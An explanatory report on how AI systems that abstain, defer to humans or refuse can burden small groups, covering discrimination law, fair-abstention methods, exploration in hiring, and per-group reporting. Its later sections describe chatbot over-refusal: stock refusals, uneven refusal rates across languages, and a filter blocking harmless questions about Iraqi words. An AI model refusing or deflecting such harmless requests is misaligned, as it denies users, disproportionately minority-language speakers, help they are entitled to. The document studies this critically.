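Direct age discrimination, unlike other direct discrimination, is lawful if the provider can justify it. Another exception, added in 2012, lets a provider of age-restricted services turn away people who look too young and cannot prove their age, if it has announced a policy such as Challenge 25. These exceptions apply only to complaints about age, so if the software stopped adults of one ethnic group more often than others, those adults could still bring a claim of indirect race discrimination.

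### Would a warning be better than silence?

Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings to selective abstention because staff keep the information and have a reason to think harder about the case. They conclude that selective abstention "is not a lawful solution", but this is stronger than their analysis supports, since they also say that the outcome depends on the facts. If warnings worked worse than abstention for a particular group, they would not be a less discriminatory alternative.

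Sargeant and colleagues' two cases are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that a warning could fail in several ways. A loan officer may follow an uncertain prediction anyway, or overrule a correct one out of prejudice. Busy staff may also mistake the model's low confidence for a sign that the applicant is unreliable. They cite research in which a few decision makers improved on an algorithm by overruling it, while most did no better than chance or favoured people who were already advantaged.

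The clinician experiment described earlier is another reason for doubt, because clinicians made worse diagnoses when they saw a bad prediction than when the model abstained. But those predictions carried no warning, so the experiment did not test what Sargeant and colleagues propose. A trial that compared hidden predictions, predictions without a warning and predictions with one, and reported results for each group of patients, would be much better evidence for either side.

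Warning staff does not help when the system makes decisions without them. According to Sargeant and colleagues, UK data protection law prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless legislation authorises them, a contract requires them or the person has given explicit consent. A member of staff who approves whatever the model recommends may not count as a human decision maker. Sargeant and colleagues therefore suggest that companies record the confidence score, why the system did or did not abstain, and whether the reviewer agreed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the prohibition for most kinds of personal data, but people can still ask for a human to intervene.

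### The United States and the European Union

American law has a concept called disparate impact, which is similar to indirect discrimination. In employment cases, as Cen and Raghavan explain, a worker first shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is a business necessity, and the worker can then propose an alternative that would meet the same need with less harm.

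In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government. Borrowers are in a weaker position because the federal statute on credit discrimination does not mention disparate impact. Their protection has rested largely on a regulation, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to change in November 2025.

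The EU's AI Act addresses the problem by regulating data. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, must use training and testing data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring.

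Much will depend on how regulators interpret "sufficiently". A set of 10,000 borrowers can match the population and still include only 100 people from a group that makes up 1 per cent of it. If the law requires only a proportional sample, the lender's estimate for that group may still be poor. A requirement for reliable estimates for each group would mean collecting far more records from the smallest groups than a proportional sample would include.

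## How can the cost be reduced or shared?

Laws that require representative data push developers to collect more records, but developers can also change the rule for when a system holds back or give users a better fallback when it does. Collecting more data costs money and may mean experimenting on the group that the data should help. A new rule usually makes the system somewhat less accurate for other users or takes up some of the operator's staff time. The operator pays for most of a better fallback.

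### Setting each group's share of answers

*Classification with abstention but without disparities* describes a method in which the developer decides in advance what share of each group will get an answer. The share of those answers that are favourable must also be the same in every group. Among the rules that meet both requirements, the method looks for the one with the lowest error rate.

The resulting rule has a separate band of probabilities for each group. The model answers yes above the band, answers no below it, and abstains inside it. In this invented example, a lender has ten applicants from each of two groups and wants to automatically decide eight cases in each group. The numbers are the applicants' estimated chances of repaying, in per cent.

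| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 95, 90, 85, 80 | 80, 70, 60, 50 |
| Passed to a person | 70, 60 | 40, 30 |
| Rejected | 50, 40, 30, 20 | 20, 15, 10, 5 |

If the estimates are correct, about 24 per cent of the automatic decisions will be wrong. Without the requirement of equal approval rates, the lender could decide the same number of cases automatically and get 21 per cent wrong. The rule also gives a loan to an applicant in group B with a 50 per cent chance of repaying but rejects an applicant in group A with the same chance, which could itself be direct discrimination under the UK law described earlier.

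The developer can find these bands by running a finished model on a fresh sample of people from each group. The sample doesn't need to show who repaid, because both requirements concern only which answers the model gives, not whether they are right. Such unlabelled data are often easier to get for a minority than records with known outcomes. However, the method's guarantee is weaker for smaller samples. With two groups and 10,000 people from one of them, it keeps that group's share of answers within 2.4 percentage points of the target, with 95 per cent certainty. With 100 people, it allows a difference of 26 points, although the typical difference would be much smaller.

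Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on census records, to predict high incomes, and on 1,000 German credit records. They required equal treatment of women and men. In the census data, moderate abstention was enough for the adjusted model to match or exceed the original model's accuracy for both sexes. In the credit data, abstaining on 1 per cent of cases preserved accuracy and made the decisions much fairer, but the results varied more because there were so few records.

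The method controls how many answers a group gets, not how accurate they are. If the model's estimates for a small group are poor, people in that group may get their full share of answers but more wrong ones than other people. The system also needs data on each person's group when it makes a decision. A developer could deliberately send more of a disadvantaged group's cases to human reviewers, but Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their approach assumes those reviewers decide accurately and fairly.

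### Making confidence mean the same in every group

In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) aimed to prevent abstention from making any group's answers worse. Sufficiency means that once the model has summarised what it knows about a person, learning the person's group would add nothing to the prediction. A developer can then adjust the model's confidence scores so that 80 per cent confidence means an 80 per cent chance of being right in every group. Bu and colleagues proved that, with such scores, raising the confidence required to answer improves accuracy for every group, because the answers with the lowest confidence scores in each group are also the least accurate.

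To train such a model, they fitted a separate predictor for each group to the same summary. They penalised the summary whenever the predictor for a person's own group did better than one picked at random, since this meant the summary had different implications for different groups. The finished model uses one predictor for everybody, so it requires group labels only during training.

The table compares standard training with this method. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right. The figures are averages over all levels of coverage, from answering few cases to answering all of them.

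| Data | Gap in precision between groups, standard | Gap with sufficiency | Overall accuracy, standard | Accuracy with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 22.0 points | 2.1 points | 93.1% | 88.7% |
| Celebrity photographs | 9.4 points | 1.3 points | 85.2% | 97.5% |
| Online comments | 2.6 points | 1.0 points | 88.8% | 94.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 6.4 points | 3.1 points | 92.9% | 93.4% |

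The gap shrank in all four datasets. Overall accuracy fell only in the census data, from which Bu and colleagues had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to make the problem harder. That test is probably the closest to the situation of a group with few examples in the data.

Sufficiency does not ensure that groups get equal numbers of answers. As in the language comparison, confidence scores can be equally reliable for two groups but pass the threshold far more often for one. A developer who wants both accurate answers and similar coverage will usually need to improve the predictions for the group that gets fewer answers, not just the confidence scores.

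### Groups that overlap

Both methods can be fair between women and men, and between older and younger people, and still fail older women. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) covers any list of groups the developer names in advance, including overlapping groups. The system must be able to tell from its information about a person which of these groups they belong to.

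One method builds a single model that rarely gives a wrong answer. For each group on a given list, the model abstains only slightly more often, if at all, than the best rule for that group from a set of simpler rules that never make mistakes. This protects the listed groups from unnecessary abstention. But if every rule in the set has to abstain on most of a group to avoid mistakes, the model may do so too.

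The guarantee is also weak for small groups, because it limits extra abstentions as a share of the whole population. If the limit is 1 per cent of all cases, the model can make at most 5 extra abstentions per 100 members of a group that makes up a fifth of the population, but it can abstain on every member of a group that makes up 1 per cent. A developer can set a stricter limit, but then needs a more accurate model to start from. Casacuberta and Kanade tested the method only on artificial data, so it is not yet clear how well it would protect small groups in practice.

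### Giving uncertain candidates a bonus

None of these rules gives the system any new information about the people it is unsure of. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a way to learn more about them, using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs, and only about a tenth of interviews led to a hire.

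Li and colleagues trained a model on the applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would get a job if interviewed. They then compared two ways of choosing candidates in the following 16 months. One picked the candidates with the highest predictions. The other used the score

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty was larger for candidates whose characteristics were unusual in the training data. This is the reverse of a pessimistic rule. After every 100 applicants, both versions learned from the new interview results.

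The table also includes a version of the bonus without any information about race, ethnicity or sex, and a version of the ordinary model with a quota that matched the mix of applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9% | 34% | 57% | 10% |
| Model without a bonus | 4% | 40% | 56% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus | 24% | 33% | 43% | 27% |
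| Model with a bonus, no demographic data | 14% | 23% | 63% | slightly under 27% |
| Model without a bonus, with a quota | 19% | 24% | 58% | about 10% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. The ordinary model chose them less than half as often as the recruiters did, while the model with the bonus chose them more than twice as often. The model with the bonus produced about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, but still far more than the recruiters' choices did. The quota did badly, probably because Li and colleagues applied it to small batches of applicants. The model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic candidate from each batch, however many good ones had applied.

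The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because nobody knows how the applicants recruiters rejected would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues inferred this from similar applicants who were interviewed. The inference would fail if recruiters had noticed something important that wasn't in the data. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the candidates strict recruiters picked were no more likely to get a job than those lenient recruiters picked, which suggests that recruiters noticed little that wasn't in the data.

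A live system might behave differently, because the models in this test could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. The bonus for unusual candidates therefore shrank more slowly than it would in real use. Neither model clearly improved during the 16 months. The study also judged candidates' quality by whether the company hired them, and the company's managers may have been biased. Even so, the study is good evidence that a system can give unfamiliar people more chances without choosing worse candidates than recruiters do.

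The clinic described earlier subtracted its penalties and gave the small group the default treatment, X. If it had added them as bonuses instead, the newer treatment, Y, would have scored 0.90 and X 0.65, and the group would have received Y. If Y were really the worse treatment, with an average of 0.50, the clinic would give it to at most about 75 more patients before the bonus shrank enough to rule it out for good. When a deduction wrongly rules out a treatment, the mistake can last indefinitely because the clinic doesn't collect the data that would correct it.

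### Collecting data where the model does worst

A developer can also seek out examples from the group that needs them most. Adding 900 records from the lender's small group would cut the standard error for that group by about two-thirds, while adding 900 to the records of its 10,000 other borrowers would reduce their error only from 0.30 to 0.29 percentage points.

In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020), Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues turned this idea into a simple procedure, which repeatedly finds the group the model currently serves worst and updates the model on a new example from that group. They proved that, for certain standard types of model, the worst-served group's average loss approaches the lowest level any model of that type could achieve. But the procedure needs separate test data to identify the worst-served group, and the smallest group's test sample limits how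 strong the guarantee can be. A related paper, *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021), addresses how to divide a fixed number of examples between groups for the same purpose.

In one experiment, Abernethy and colleagues predicted which of about 100,000 diabetes patients would return to hospital. The procedure reduced errors for the two oldest age groups. In two smaller datasets, results improved for the worst-served group but typically got worse for the others. Because the experiments used existing records and recruited nobody new, they are closer to the group-robust training described earlier than to a test of how much new data would help.

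If a group's outcomes are simply hard to predict, the procedure will keep sampling that group even though more examples barely help. To limit this, Abernethy and colleagues suggest taking some of the examples from the whole population. They also warn that a model trained on biased labels, such as past arrests or hiring decisions, will learn the bias more faithfully.

### Is it fair to experiment on the people who need the data?

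In lending or medicine, getting a new record may mean making a loan the lender would otherwise refuse, or trying a treatment that looks worse. Exploration then puts today's users at risk to benefit later ones. It also involves a larger share of small groups. A study that needs 900 new records from each group would involve 9 per cent of a group of 10,000 people, but 0.09 per cent of a group of a million.

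In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues showed that the presence of a majority can increase this burden. They imagined a navigation app that must learn which of two bridges is faster. The majority, 95 per cent of drivers, can only use the top bridge. Most minority drivers can only use the bottom one, and a few can use either.

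An app that favours uncertain options soon has plenty of data about the top bridge, because the majority always uses it. It therefore sends minority drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge, to learn more about it. If the app served only the minority, it would have more data about the bottom bridge and would send these drivers over the top one. So the majority's data slows them down when the top bridge is faster and saves them time when the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always do about as well as the better of the two arrangements, serving the minority alone or together with the majority.

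However, the possible loss in this example is small. With a million drivers, the bridges would differ by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 2,500 minority drivers would have a choice, so together they could lose at most 2.5 points. The result proves that more data can make a minority worse off, but it doesn't show that large losses are common.

Raghavan and colleagues also found that the harm almost disappears if users' circumstances vary enough. A system that always picks the option that looks best will then try a wide range of options, so it has little need to experiment. But they assume that the same options bring the same results for both groups, so their finding does not cover a treatment that works differently in a group with few records.

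Whether exploration is fair depends on how much harm a failed trial does and who bears it. In the hiring study, an unsuccessful interview took up the company's employees' time, but it gave the candidate a chance they would otherwise have missed. Some stronger candidates may have lost a place, but people in the unfamiliar group mostly benefited. When the harm falls on the person being tested, as when a patient gets a worse treatment, the group needs the protections of a medical trial, such as informed consent and a rule for stopping early. A lender could reduce the risk to borrowers by exploring with small loans and absorbing the losses itself.

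### Making the fallback less costly

Some of the burden would disappear if users suffered less harm when a system abstained. At the clinic whose model answers only when it is at least 90 per cent confident, one patient faces a six-month wait for a specialist. If the clinic shortened her wait enough, the same threshold would suit her as well as it suits everyone else. The model would abstain just as often, but the clinic, rather than the patient, would bear the burden of its caution.

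When a system has low confidence about what a user wants, it can respond with a question. Suppose gpt-6-luna had done this in the language comparison, turning its best guess into a yes-or-no question such as "Do you want to know the time?" If users always answered correctly, the number of requests that need a person would fall from 64 to 32 in every 100 in Swahili and from 41 to 19 in English, narrowing the gap from 23 to 13. Swahili speakers would still have to answer more questions than English speakers.

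Halving the number of cases can cut the average wait by much more than half. If the single Swahili-speaking reviewer in the earlier example received four cases an hour instead of eight, the average wait would fall from 24 minutes to 4. Adding a second reviewer would cut it to about one minute even with all eight cases, which is about as short as the wait in English. But serving this small group as quickly would leave each reviewer idle 60 per cent of the time.

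When a request looks harmful, a model can give a partial answer instead of refusing. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way to train models to judge whether their answer would be unsafe, rather than whether the user means harm. The model first learns to reason about the company's safety policies. Further training penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity, and rewards the model for helping the user directly or suggesting a safe alternative. The model can therefore explain the general principle behind something dangerous but omit the instructions.

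OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its older model o3. GPT-5 gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Its remaining mistakes were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models also differ in other respects, but controlled experiments showed the same pattern. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative approach that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

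The OpenAI paper does not distinguish between languages, so it cannot show whether speakers of low-resource languages benefit as much as other users. They may benefit less, because a useful partial answer takes more skill than a stock refusal, and chatbots often write poorly in languages such as Zulu. Safety training in many languages has also changed refusal rates very unevenly. Better training cannot help if a separate filter blocks the request first, as apparently happened with the questions about everyday Iraqi words.

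### What developers would have to report

Users and regulators can't tell whether any of these remedies works unless developers publish results for each group. A single figure is easy to misread, so a useful report would combine at least five figures.

| Figure for each group | How to calculate it | Why it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | refused requests as a share of harmless requests | a model that does not understand a request may not refuse it |
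| Deflections | replies that neither refuse nor answer, as a share of harmless requests | an automatic judge may miss them in a language it reads badly |
| Accuracy when answered | right answers as a share of all answers given | skipping difficult cases raises it |
| Waiting time | time from the system holding back to a final decision, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | people who give up may vanish from the records |
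| Successful appeals | reversed decisions as a share of everyone held back | a low figure can mean few mistakes or few people able to appeal |

Reports on these systems should give accuracy alongside coverage, and the success rate of appeals alongside the number of wrongly stopped people who remain shut out. Suppose a system wrongly stops 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 40 people appeal and 30 succeed. In the second, 5 appeal and 4 succeed. The second group has the higher success rate, 80 per cent against 75, but 96 of its members remain shut out, compared with 70 in the first.

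Developers also need to test more requests from small groups than those groups' share of users would suggest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5 and 10 per cent, a developer needs about 430 harmless requests from each group. A random sample of 10,000 requests would include only about 100 from a group that sends 1 per cent of all requests.

Language is easy to record, but many companies do not know their users' ethnicity, and guessing it from names or writing style is unreliable. Companies could ask volunteers to state their ethnic group and share their results for an audit, and keep this information separate from the data that the system uses for decisions. The volunteers would have to include people who were turned away, because a survey of current customers would miss anyone who never got an account.
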